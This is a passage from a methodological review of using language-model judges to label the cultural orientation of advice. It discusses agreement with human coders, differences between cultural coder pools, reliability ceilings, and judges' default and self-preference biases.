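Contreras's judges agreed with human coders more closely on each model's average score than on single replies. The correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.78 for guardedness and from 0.14 to 0.38 for deference. Each average drew on a median of 37 human ratings, so many random errors cancelled out. The deference result is still weak, because a correlation of 0.38 across 25 models falls just short of statistical significance. Contreras chose the 300 replies to include low, middling and high scores from the judges. That wider spread tends to raise correlations, so agreement might be lower on an ordinary set of replies.

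Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel out in the average, and they can also shrink the measured differences between models. Suppose a judge model labels one in five harmony-focused replies as autonomy and makes no other mistakes. If one generator model's true shares are 50% autonomy, 40% harmony and 10% duty, and another's are 70%, 20% and 10%, the judge's labels will give autonomy shares of 58% and 74%. The ranking is correct, but both shares are too high and the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16.

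Judges and people can also agree on averages while relying on different evidence. In Contreras's data, the judges' verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's scores. The judges were apparently measuring mostly length, while the people were also responding to something else. Similarly, a judge of orientation could rank models fairly well by how often they mention family, but it would misjudge a model that mentioned family often but told users to ignore it.

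### What this suggests for the three labels

Agreement on autonomy, duty and harmony can only be inferred from these other coding tasks. It should be highest when the reply states its deciding reason. A coder can justify the label by pointing to the role in "Stay, you're the eldest" or the wish in "Take it, it's what you want." With a clear codebook, kappa for such replies might come close to the 0.7 that Arif and colleagues found for documented norms.

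Harmony will probably be the hardest label. Advisers often express it through a procedure, such as a family meeting or a delay, without saying that the decision depends on the family's agreement. A family meeting could also be a way to announce a decision already made. On these replies, agreement between judge models and human coders might be closer to the 0.5 that Wan and colleagues' best judge reached on the outsider's stance. A pilot could easily prove either guess wrong.

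If harmony is the hardest label to assign, errors will affect the three shares unequally, because the judge will label the harmony replies it misses as autonomy or duty by default.

Long replies may cause the opposite error when coders can tick several orientations. In Goodall and colleagues' study, longer texts made the models more likely to report features that weren't there. An increase of one standard deviation in log length cut the odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42%. A long reply that mentions ageing parents, a dream job and a family dinner could therefore get a tick for each, even if only one affects the recommendation.

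The models also had 90% lower odds of detecting a feature with several possible values than one that was simply present or absent. This suggests that judges would do better with three yes-or-no questions than with one choice among three labels, although answering yes to all three wouldn't show which consideration was decisive.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the most that a judge model can achieve, because human labels are the standard and a model can't predict the arbitrary part of a person's label. Two people independently coded part of Goodall and colleagues' data, and in that part the models tended to do better on features where the coders agreed more. The correlation was 0.61, though across only six features.

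A good judge model can agree with a human coder more often than another human coder does. Suppose two people code a yes-or-no label that is split evenly, and each is right 80% of the time with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), for a kappa of 0.36. A judge that was always right would agree with each of them 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.60.

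The same holds for correlations. If human scores have a reliability of r, an error-free judge could reach a correlation of √r with them, which is higher than r. For the verbosity averages in Contreras's study, the human scores had a reliability of 0.31, so their noise limits the correlation to √0.31, or 0.56. The judges came close to that limit, at 0.53. Treating 0.31 as the ceiling would wrongly imply that they had beaten people.

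The limit set by the square root of the reliability also helps explain the weak result for deference. On single replies, the human scores had a reliability of 0.20, which allows a correlation of up to 0.45, but the judges reached only 0.14. Noise in the human ratings therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall. For guardedness, the limit is 0.66 and the judges reached 0.60, so they had little room to improve.

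Low agreement between human coders sometimes reflects poor preparation more than a difficult concept. Contreras's raters had only two practice items. Nakamura and colleagues' coders agreed far more after the codebook was revised, so the apparent limit on their agreement had been too low.

Matching human reliability means little when the human coders barely agree with each other. Goodall and colleagues report that some models slightly exceeded human reliability on the most difficult features. On one of these, synchronised movement other than dancing or marching, the two human coders' kappa was 0.25. If agreement on harmony were that low, a judge model could match the human coders and its count of harmony-focused advice would still be nearly worthless.

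The comparison also favours the models because it measures their agreement by F1 and the coders' by kappa. For a yes-or-no feature, F1 is never lower than kappa. Suppose 20 of 100 texts describe dancing, and a model finds 16 of them but also reports dancing in 4 others. Its F1 is 0.80 and its kappa is 0.75.

Models and human coders can also have similar agreement scores while making opposite errors. Goodall and colleagues' human coders missed features far more often than they reported absent ones, with average error rates of 51% and 4%. Most of the models tended to over-report features. A judge with that tendency could match human coders' kappa on harmony and still label much more of the advice as harmony-focused.

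Even a correctly calculated limit applies only to the coder pool that set it. Contreras recruited only people who lived in one of six English-speaking countries and had English as their main language, so the limits might differ for coders in Lagos or Chennai.

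## Do coders from different cultures agree, and whom does the judge resemble?

Suppose two coder pools label the same 100 replies with the same codebook, and each pool settles on one label per reply. A judge model matches pool A on 80 replies and pool B on 50. A study that combined the two pools would report 65% agreement, which is too low for pool A and too high for pool B.

The combined figure also depends on which coders the researchers hired. With the same judge and the same replies, it would be about 77% if they hired nine coders from pool A's background for every one from pool B's, and about 53% if they reversed the proportions.

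The separate figures also show that the two pools disagreed with each other on at least 30 replies. The judge differed from pool B on 50 replies but from pool A on only 20, so it must have matched A and not B on at least 30. A study that hired coders only from pool A's background would report 80% agreement with the judge and would not detect this disagreement.

Nobody yet knows how common such a split is for advice. Mixed groups of coders don't reveal it, and Negru and colleagues used a mixed group of four annotators and combined their scores into a single median. Six other studies come closer, but none had people from several cultures code the same advice for orientation.

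### Two pools and one set of images

The most direct comparison of coder pools used pictures. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOIR DIRE, a set of 626 items named after the pretrial questioning of possible jurors for bias. Each item has an AI-generated image and a question that calls for a judgment on a scale from 1 to 5. The images show food, people and their clothes, or buildings and symbols. Half are American and half are mainland Chinese, in matched pairs such as a celebratory meal from each country. In a typical case, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

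Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators rated the items. Annotators largely agreed within each pool, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. The two pools' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points.

Random error in the ratings can't explain this. The earlier formula for the reliability of two judges' average extends to k people whose individual ratings have a reliability of r:

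kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Treating alpha as r gives a reliability of about 0.97 for the average of the five American annotators and 0.93 for the average of the five Chinese annotators. Averages this reliable would correlate strongly if the two groups shared a standard.

The pools agreed somewhat more than the overall correlation of −0.12 suggests. Within a single group of images, such as Chinese food, their ratings correlated positively, though only at 0.04 to 0.39. On average, the American pool rated American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while the Chinese pool rated Chinese images 0.85 points higher than American ones. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whose food and clothes look better.

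Both pools rated 227 items 4 or higher and 39 items 2 or lower, which leaves 360 contested items, or 58%. These figures don't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general, because Lee and colleagues wrote the questions so that the pools might differ. They excluded a cup of instant noodles, for example, because both pools rated it about the same in a pilot.

### Why the judges landed nearer the Chinese pool

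Lee and colleagues then had six models rate the images, three from American companies (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). On average, the models' ratings were closer to the Chinese pool's (1.03 points away) than to the American pool's (1.37 points away).

| Images | Average distance from the American pool | Average distance from the Chinese pool |
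|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Most of the gap arises because the judges rarely gave low ratings. Depending on the judge, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 images that the American pool rated 2 or lower, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 no more than 24% of the time.

Across the images, the judges' ratings tended to be closer to those of whichever pool had rated the image higher, and on Chinese images that was usually the Chinese pool. This fits well with the judges giving high ratings regardless of culture, which requires no knowledge of Chinese food. For example, if the Chinese pool gives a Chinese dish 4 and the American pool gives it 2, a judge that gives every dish 4 matches the Chinese pool exactly. The same judge would match the American pool on an American dish with the ratings reversed.

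Lee and colleagues argue that the judges still lean towards the Chinese pool after allowing for the missing low ratings. Their main evidence comes from prompts that told the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person. When this persona matched the culture of the image, the average distance from that culture's pool fell from 1.09 to 0.81. But with an American persona, five of the six judges still rated Chinese images closer to the Chinese pool.

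This is inconclusive because the American persona didn't restore the low ratings either. Even with the most effective version, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 to only 22% to 27% of the images that the American pool had rated that low. The apparent remaining cultural lean may reflect the same tendency to avoid low ratings. Every judge's ratings also correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool's, which is better evidence of a lean. Rating everything a point too high wouldn't produce that pattern, but compressing all the low ratings into the middle of the scale might.

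Example ratings made things slightly worse. Lee and colleagues showed the judges five images with human ratings, one for each point on the scale, before asking for a new rating. The judges gave no more low ratings to Chinese images than before, and their share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Whether the example ratings came from the American or the Chinese pool made little difference. A researcher who adds a few examples coded by people in Lagos therefore can't assume that the judge will code as they do.

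A judge's country of origin had a small effect on which pool it resembled. On Chinese images, both groups of models were much closer to the Chinese pool. The American models were 1.00 points from the Chinese pool and 1.74 from the American pool, compared with 0.88 and 1.92 for the Chinese models. Across all images, a model's origin shifted the balance between the pools by about 0.1 points, and the effect disappeared when Lee and colleagues used correlations instead of distances. Adding a Chinese judge to an American one would therefore do little to balance a jury on this task.

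The judges agreed only weakly even with the pool they matched better, with a weighted kappa of at most 0.27. The kappa between the two human pools was below zero, so by this measure a judge could agree with people better than the pools agreed with each other and still be a poor substitute for either.

These findings concern only pictures of food, clothes and buildings, and ten annotators aged 24 to 30, so they give no reason to expect that a judge of advice will lean towards Chinese or American coders. The mechanism is more likely to carry over to advice. If a judge rarely gives a 1 or a 2 on a scale from collectivist to individualist, its scores will be closer to those of whichever coder pool gives higher scores, and the researcher may mistake this for agreement with that pool's view of family life. Counting how often the judge uses each score would reveal the problem.

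Lee and colleagues also required annotators to be fluent in both cultures, and they expect that this narrowed the gap between the pools. Studies of advice will also have to decide whether to require this. Coders who know both cultures can read replies in either language, but using them may hide some of the disagreement the study is meant to find.

### Judges tested on one community at a time

More studies have compared judges with people from the community that a text is about. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 19 people from five African communities score AI-generated picture stories about everyday life with diabetes. Each person scored about 40 stories written for their own community, from 0 to 100, on how well the stories fitted its way of life. Five judge models scored the same stories using the same instructions.

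| Community | Raters | Agreement among raters (intraclass correlation) | Correlation of the five judges with the raters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | About 0.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | About 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | About 0.6 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

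The correlations depended more on the community than on the choice of judge. Qwen-3.5-9B, the best judge for the AmaXhosa stories, had the lowest correlation of the five judges for the Xichangana stories. With only about 40 stories per community, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.5 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. But the gap between Luo and Kikuyu is unlikely to be due to chance for any of the judges. Both communities are in Kenya, so pooling the Kenyan stories would have hidden this gap.

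Noise in the human scores doesn't explain the weak AmaXhosa result. With two raters and a reliability of about 0.6 each, their average has a reliability of about 0.75, so an error-free judge could reach a correlation of about 0.87. The best judge reached only 0.40. But two people are a very small sample, and they may share opinions that other AmaXhosa people don't.

The Xichangana stories show why correlation isn't enough. The raters gave them an average of 24.5 out of 100, with little variation, and the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. One rater objected that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. Another said that nobody would wear a hat to a hospital consultation, because it is disrespectful. A judge may rate the same story as fluent and locally detailed. For the Kikuyu stories, the error went the other way, and Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored them 14 to 16 points lower than the raters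 did. Subtracting the same amount from every community's score would therefore make some scores less accurate.

A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and nearly useless on another. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain Igbo customs, such as how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. A native-speaking linguist and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each scored 1,238 of the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. The researchers left out Gemini's answers to avoid self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing.

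The weighted kappa between the judge and the linguist was 0.83 for the quality of the language, but below 0.12 for whether the answer was true to Igbo culture, where the judge gave much higher scores. For whether the answer suited the situation, the rank correlation was 0.88 but the weighted kappa was 0.26. The judge ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the linguist but scored them 0.79 points higher on average, on a scale with a range of only two points.

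The low kappa for cultural accuracy should be interpreted with some care because the linguist gave most answers a zero, which tends to lower kappa. Uzor and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one linguist, they can't yet separate the judge's mistakes from that person's severity, and they plan to have two people score 100 to 200 of the items.

*JuICE* (2026) uses 1,050 replies that language models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. A fifth of the replies were how-to advice, and the rest were stories and creative ideas. Forty-four native speakers took part, and two from the relevant country marked anything in each reply that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong. One Indonesian story, for example, described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

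The best judge reached an F1 of 0.51 at finding the errors, and no judge found more than 48% of those that the human annotators had spotted. The judges were worst at noticing when a reply left out something important. The six strongest found only 19% to 31% of these omissions, compared with 38% to 69% of plain factual errors about a culture. Omissions can also affect how a coder rates orientation. A coder who expects any sensible adviser to mention the parents will notice when a reply about moving abroad doesn't, and may rate that reply as more strongly autonomy-focused than the judge does.

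*JuICE* kept an error only if all the human validators agreed on it. This gives the judges a fair standard to meet, but it also removes anything that one Korean reader found odd and another didn't. The results therefore compare the judges with the shared view inside each country and don't measure how much people there disagree.

Agreement was much higher in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The judge, GPT-5.2, decided whether a model's reply noticed a cultural problem hidden in a request, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where many people find this disrespectful. One native speaker in each of seven countries labelled 50 replies. Across all 350 replies, the judge's labels matched the native speakers' 87.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. The task probably made agreement easier, because the judge and the speakers only had to check whether the reply mentioned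 a specific problem.

The pooled figure could still hide poor agreement in one country. If the judge had matched 48 of 50 labels in six countries and only 19 of 50 in the seventh, the total would be about the same. Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because each country had only one annotator and a low figure might reflect an unusual annotator rather than the country.

None of these four studies had a second pool of raters score the same texts. A judge that disagrees with Igbo or AmaXhosa raters may be applying another culture's standards or may lack information about theirs. These problems call for different remedies, and telling them apart would require several pools to code the same texts.

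### Evidence that coders' backgrounds matter little

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison, suggests the opposite. It used four sets of English texts that people had already rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled the same texts, each with three different prompts. The researchers then examined what predicted whether a model would agree with a particular annotator.

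The annotator's gender, race and education made little difference. The probability that a model agreed with any one group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The small differences weren't consistent either, since the models agreed slightly more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but slightly more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The best predictor by far was how much people disagreed about the text. Brown and colleagues measured this by normalised entropy:

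H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

where p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label x and n is the number of possible labels. For a yes-or-no label, H is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.47 if annotators split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, as Brown and colleagues recognise. If ten people split five to five, no answer can match more than five of them, whereas the majority answer in a nine-to-one split matches nine. Entropy also doesn't depend on who gave which answer, so a split between five American and five Chinese annotators has the same entropy as an even split unrelated to nationality. Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without entropy and still found little effect of the annotators' backgrounds, so including entropy hadn't hidden a large difference between the groups.

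They conclude that researchers needn't worry much about models underrepresenting particular groups when they label texts. That seems fair for the groups and tasks in the study, though all three models are now old. The conclusion doesn't extend to coders from different countries, because the study doesn't group annotators by country, and two of its four datasets used annotators meant to represent the general population of the United States. Men and women from the same state have probably heard similar advice about matters such as leaving home, even if they disagree about many other things.

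### What could reconcile the results

The choice of items probably explains some of the difference. Lee and colleagues looked for questions that might divide their pools, while Brown and colleagues used collections that were not chosen to divide people by gender or race. An audit of advice will fall between the two. Dilemmas about ageing parents and arranged marriages are more likely to divide coders by culture than a sample of rude comments is, but many replies will be easy for everyone to code.

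Average agreement rates can also hide that a judge matches different pools of coders on different topics. Suppose pools A and B agree on 60 of 100 replies. The judge gives the shared label to all 60, then matches A on 20 of the remaining replies and B on the other 20. It therefore matches each pool on 80 replies, and the two agreement rates are equal. But if the judge matched A on marriage and B on work, its labels in a study of marriage advice would match A's wherever the pools disagreed.

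Something like this happened with the images, where the judges were a little nearer the American pool on American images and much nearer the Chinese pool on Chinese ones. If the two differences had been the same size, the overall average would have shown no lean toward either pool. Brown and colleagues' method estimates one effect for each group across a whole dataset, so it could miss such a pattern.

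A difference in subject can't be the whole explanation, because rating an email's politeness or a dish also takes judgment. The more important difference may be between the groups, since two nations can differ more in everyday expectations than two groups within one nation. Testing that would require coders from different nations and coders from different groups within one nation to code the same texts.

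### What a reply says and whether it is good advice

Two coders can disagree about whether a reply gives good advice and still assign it the same orientation label. If a reply says "Stay. You're the eldest and they need you," a coder in Berlin may find it unfair to the user, while a coder in Lagos may find it wise. Both can still label it duty-focused, because it gives the obligation as the reason for staying. An audit of orientation can ignore this kind of disagreement.

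The VOIR DIRE annotators answered both kinds of question. They rated each image and placed it on a scale from Chinese (−2) to American (+2). American images averaged 1.61 from the American pool and 1.70 from the Chinese pool. Chinese images averaged −1.51 and −1.68, respectively. The annotators disagreed sharply about how to rate the images but hardly at all about which culture they showed.

This is encouraging for orientation labels, which are meant to describe a reply, not grade it. The results for the Igbo answers and *XL-SafetyBench* fit the same pattern. Agreement was high on fluency and on whether a reply noticed a taboo, but low on whether an explanation was true to the culture. The Luo stories are an exception, since judges and raters agreed well on something that clearly calls for judgment.

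However, American images were easy to recognise because Lee and colleagues had the images made to look American or Chinese. Identifying the deciding reason in a piece of advice is harder. Some coders may take "It is your decision, but talk to your parents first" literally, while others hear "ask permission". They would then disagree about what the reply says, even if they all think the advice is good.

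The two kinds of disagreement can also get mixed up during coding. A coder who thinks eldest children should obviously stay may not notice duty in a reply based on the same assumption, and may record duty only when the reply emphasizes it. Another coder may choose "autonomy-focused" to say that the advice is selfish. If the codebook asks only for a label, researchers can't detect this afterwards.

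Coders could first copy the words that decide the recommendation and choose a label, and then answer a separate question about whether they would give this advice to someone in their own community. If two pools of coders agree on the labels but not on the second answer, the labels reflect the reply's orientation rather than the coders' own preferences. If they copy the same words but choose different labels, they probably understand the codebook differently, and a clearer definition may help. If they copy different words, they have read the reply differently, and clarifying the label "harmony" is unlikely to settle which reading is right.

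### Reporting agreement by coder pool

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately and treating the difference as a property of the judge. A study of advice should also report how well the pools agree with each other and what the result would be under each pool's labels. The table extends the invented example of 100 replies to a case in which the pools agree with each other on 60.

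| | Judge | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-focused | 62% | 60% | 35% |
| Duty-focused | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Harmony-focused | 24% | 25% | 50% |
| Agreement with the judge | – | 80% (kappa 0.63) | 50% (kappa 0.22) |
| Agreement with the other pool | – | 60% (kappa 0.38) | 60% (kappa 0.38) |

Pool A's coders judged that most of the advice puts the user's wishes first, while pool B's coders judged that half of it puts family harmony first. A study that validated its judge with pool A alone would report pool A's result with a respectable kappa, and readers couldn't tell from its figures that other coders might disagree. The duty share is about the same in both pools, so a claim about duty would hold with either.

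Each pool needs several coders working independently, so that agreement within a pool can be compared with agreement across pools. A study with one coder per country can't make this comparison. If coders agree with people from their own background no more often than with people from elsewhere, their disagreements reflect individual differences or an unclear codebook rather than culture. Coders in the VOIR DIRE pools clearly agree more often with people from their own background.

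With 100 replies, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and a rate of 50% has a margin of about 10. A difference between 80% and 50% is well beyond chance, but one between 80% and 74% could easily disappear in another sample.

A majority vote across pools is a poor way to resolve the differences. With three coders from pool A and two from pool B, A's reading wins every time the pools split, and the final labels hide the disagreement. The better method depends on the study's claim. A study of how advice will come across to users in Lagos should use coders from Lagos, preferably from more than one community there, given how differently the judges performed on the Luo and Kikuyu stories. A study that describes advice in general should report a range, which in the invented example would be an autonomy share of 35% to 60%.

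## Do the judge model's own defaults bias the labels?

A judge model has to return a label even when neither the reply nor the codebook makes the right one clear. The label it gives in such cases is its judge default. Suppose a codebook has no rule for "It is your decision, but talk to your parents first". One judge may always label this autonomy-focused and another harmony-focused. In a study with hundreds of such replies, that difference could determine the main result.

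Language models lean towards personal growth and self-expression when they answer questions about values. It is much less certain that they lean the same way when they label other models' advice. Most research on biased judges concerns ratings of quality, but labelling advice "duty-focused" does not rate how good it is.

### Which errors cancel

On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), a simple model of the judge's score for one reply is

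S = 3 + a + b(T − 3) + c + e

T is the reply's true orientation, the score that careful human coders would settle on. The constant a shifts every score by the same amount. The factor b stretches distances from the midpoint of 3 if it is above 1 and shrinks them if it is below 1. The term c applies only when a particular judge scores a particular generator model's replies, and e is random noise. A judge without systematic error has a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) built a regression with much the same terms for quality ratings. If two pools of human coders disagree about T, the judge has a separate set of errors relative to each.

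Suppose the advice of generator A has a true average of 4.0 and that of generator B 3.4.

| Judge's error | Score for A | Score for B | A minus B | A minus a survey score of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Shift of +0.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Distances from the midpoint halved | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Pair term of −0.4 for A | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| All three | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

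As in the audit, the shift cancels when the two generators are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with the survey. Halving the distances understates the gap between the generators but keeps them in the right order. Only the pair term can reverse the order, as it does in the last row. Noise mostly averages out. With a standard deviation of 1 and 300 replies per generator, it adds a margin of error of about 0.16 to the gap.

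Even the shift cancels only when the shifted scores still fit on the scale. A judge that scores too high can't give more than a 5 to a reply that already deserves one, so its scores for the most individualist replies end up too close together. Lee and colleagues' image judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, which had the same effect at the low end of the scale.

With category labels, even a uniform error shrinks the gap between generators, as in the earlier example of harmony-focused replies labelled autonomy. If a judge catches a share s of the autonomy-focused replies and wrongly gives the autonomy label to a share f of the others, a true autonomy share of p becomes

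p′ = f + (s − f)p

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.25, true shares of 60% for A and 40% for B are measured as 67% and 53%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to 14. If the judge also misreads B's advice more often than A's, with f = 0.35 for B, B's measured share rises to 59% and the gap falls to 8.

Labeling errors can also depend on the user's country or the language of the reply. As with the audit's language results, these errors distort comparisons between countries or languages but cancel out when comparing generators that answered the same users.

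### Defaults in the model's own answers

A judge model that usually gives autonomy-focused advice may score such advice as neutral, and the audit would then understate individualism. But the same default could raise scores if the judge treats replies that give no reason as if they appealed to the user's wishes. A researcher therefore can't tell from a model's default alone whether its labels will overstate or understate individualism.

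Models' defaults are fairly well established. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten value-survey questions to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open ones. They placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries on two axes, one of which runs from concern with survival to self-expression. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including the four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half.

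The exact positions are far less reliable. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation from rerunning the question to the variation from rewording it, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so the noise was larger than the differences between models. This undermines claims that one model is more self-expressive than another. It weakens the finding that the models lean the same way less, because models that resemble each other have a small spread and so a high ratio.

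Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in everyday dilemmas. For *Growth First, Care Second?*, they collected 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 resulting values under four headings. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked an option in every dilemma. On all four forums, all three models favoured options based on exploration and growth over those based on benevolence and connection.

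GPT-4o was both a coder and a subject in this study, so its own defaults could bias the labels. If it tends to describe attractive options as "growth", part of the measured preference for growth comes from the coding. Two of the researchers reviewed 800 of its labels and accepted 92%, so gross errors are unlikely. However, they saw each label and its justification before deciding, which makes a plausible label easy to accept.

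Neither study shows that models misread other people's text. An eldest daughter who moved abroad for her career can still recognise "Stay, you're the eldest" as an appeal to duty, and a model that would have advised her to go may recognise it just as well.

A task with descriptive labels gives better evidence that models can misread text. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), three models labelled tweets as against abortion, in favour or neither. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% as against and Zephyr 27.9%, with most of the shortfall going to "neither". Even if every "against" label from Mistral and Qwen was correct, each model missed at least 35% of the opposing tweets. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the closest estimate was only 53.9%.

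The cause might be the models' own politics, training that discourages strong statements on sensitive subjects, or failure to understand a terse tweet. The equivalent in advice would be a judge that gives a 3, or "no dominant orientation", to replies that clearly take a side. In the error model, this is a shrink. If most of the advice were autonomy-focused, an audit with such a judge would under-report it, whereas the usual worry is that an audit would over-report it.

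A codebook limits how much a judge model's defaults can affect its labels. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses a panel of models to place political actors on scales, argues that raters need written anchors because each otherwise falls back on a folk theory of the region. A researcher could test whether defaults matter by having several judge models answer the dilemmas themselves. If the judges that give the most autonomy-focused advice also make the largest errors against human labels, the default is a plausible cause. If the two are unrelated, the errors probably have another cause.

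### Text that resembles the judge's own

Self-preference would appear in the error model as a pair term. It is hard to measure because a judge that rates its own replies highly may have written good ones. Researchers need an independent measure of quality, and much of their disagreement comes from choosing different measures.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings to check whether models favour their own answers. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then rated all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained annotators also rated every answer. After the researchers adjusted for the human scores, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rated their own answers too highly. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their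 own families.

The annotators' average alpha was only 0.28, partly because most answers got high marks. At that level of agreement, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.54. Adjusting for scores this noisy can't remove every real difference in quality, and the estimates of self-preference may include some of what remains.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a panel of three other models as the reference instead. Each judge chose between its own reply and a competitor's, and the panel judged the same pairs. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own replies 21.6 percentage points more often than the panel did, and the 70B version 0.4 points more often. When another model rewrote the replies in a single style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the 8B model and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B. This suggests that judges respond partly to familiar style.

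The panel agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 comparisons, which the paper calls high consistency. But the panel and the annotators each preferred the larger model's replies about two thirds of the time, so they would agree on 54% by chance. Kappa is about 0.43, which is a weak basis for measuring an excess of a few points.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models choose story ingredients, such as an event or a character, instead of writing prose. Each model made 30 selections, each with 20 of 200 ready-made ingredients. The same models then rated the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

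Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Much of this was deserved, since Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, also got high scores from nearly every other judge. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It dropped to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores.

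Self-preference averaged near zero, but in a further analysis with all ten judges, it varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality rated. Some judges may therefore have favoured their own selections while others rated theirs lower, and these biases would cancel out in the average. A study that uses only one or two judges can't rely on this cancellation.

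Self-preference persisted when models judged full answers to medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them, by 1.22 positions on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

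The ranking itself produces a small part of this. When a judge moves its own answer up, the other seven move down on average, so each answer also ranks lower with outside judges. If every judge moved its own answer up by x positions, the measure would be x + x/7, so x would be about 1.07.

The same study shows why the constant shift needs to be separated from the pair term. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a 0-to-5 scale. The most likely explanation is that Terra is a strict marker, which lowers every score it gives but doesn't affect its rankings. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study compares judges only with each other and can't show whose rankings were right.

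Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found pair terms in both directions. Three models wrote 90 texts on assigned topics, such as a parking appeal and a report on sleep, and each model marked all of them out of 10. Popov used the six pairings of a judge with a competitor's text to estimate how strict each judge was and how good each writer was, then predicted the marks each judge would give its own texts. GPT-6.1 Sol marked its own texts 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own 0.28 lower. In the medical study, the earlier Claude Sonnet 5 had favoured its own answers. A researcher therefore can't reuse a correction from another task or another version of the same model.

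The simplest explanation for the conflict is that self-preference is a preference for the judge's own writing style. It disappeared when judges had no prose to read and shrank when replies shared a style. In the medical study, it persisted when names were hidden and weakened slightly when they were shown. But style is hard to separate from content. The medical judges may have favoured answers that reasoned about a case as they would, which is closer to a difference of medical opinion than to a preference for a familiar style.

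Applying any of this to orientation labels is conjecture. A judge's preference for a reply could raise its helpfulness rating, but wouldn't by itself make the judge more likely to call the reply duty-focused or harmony-focused. It could bias the label if the judge associates one label with good advice. A judge might also label its own model's advice more accurately, because both use phrases such as "set a boundary" in the same way. In that case, the errors would fall mainly on the other generators' advice. The 2026 audit avoided the most direct form of the problem because its two judges came from different companies than the three generators.

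### A stated country or name

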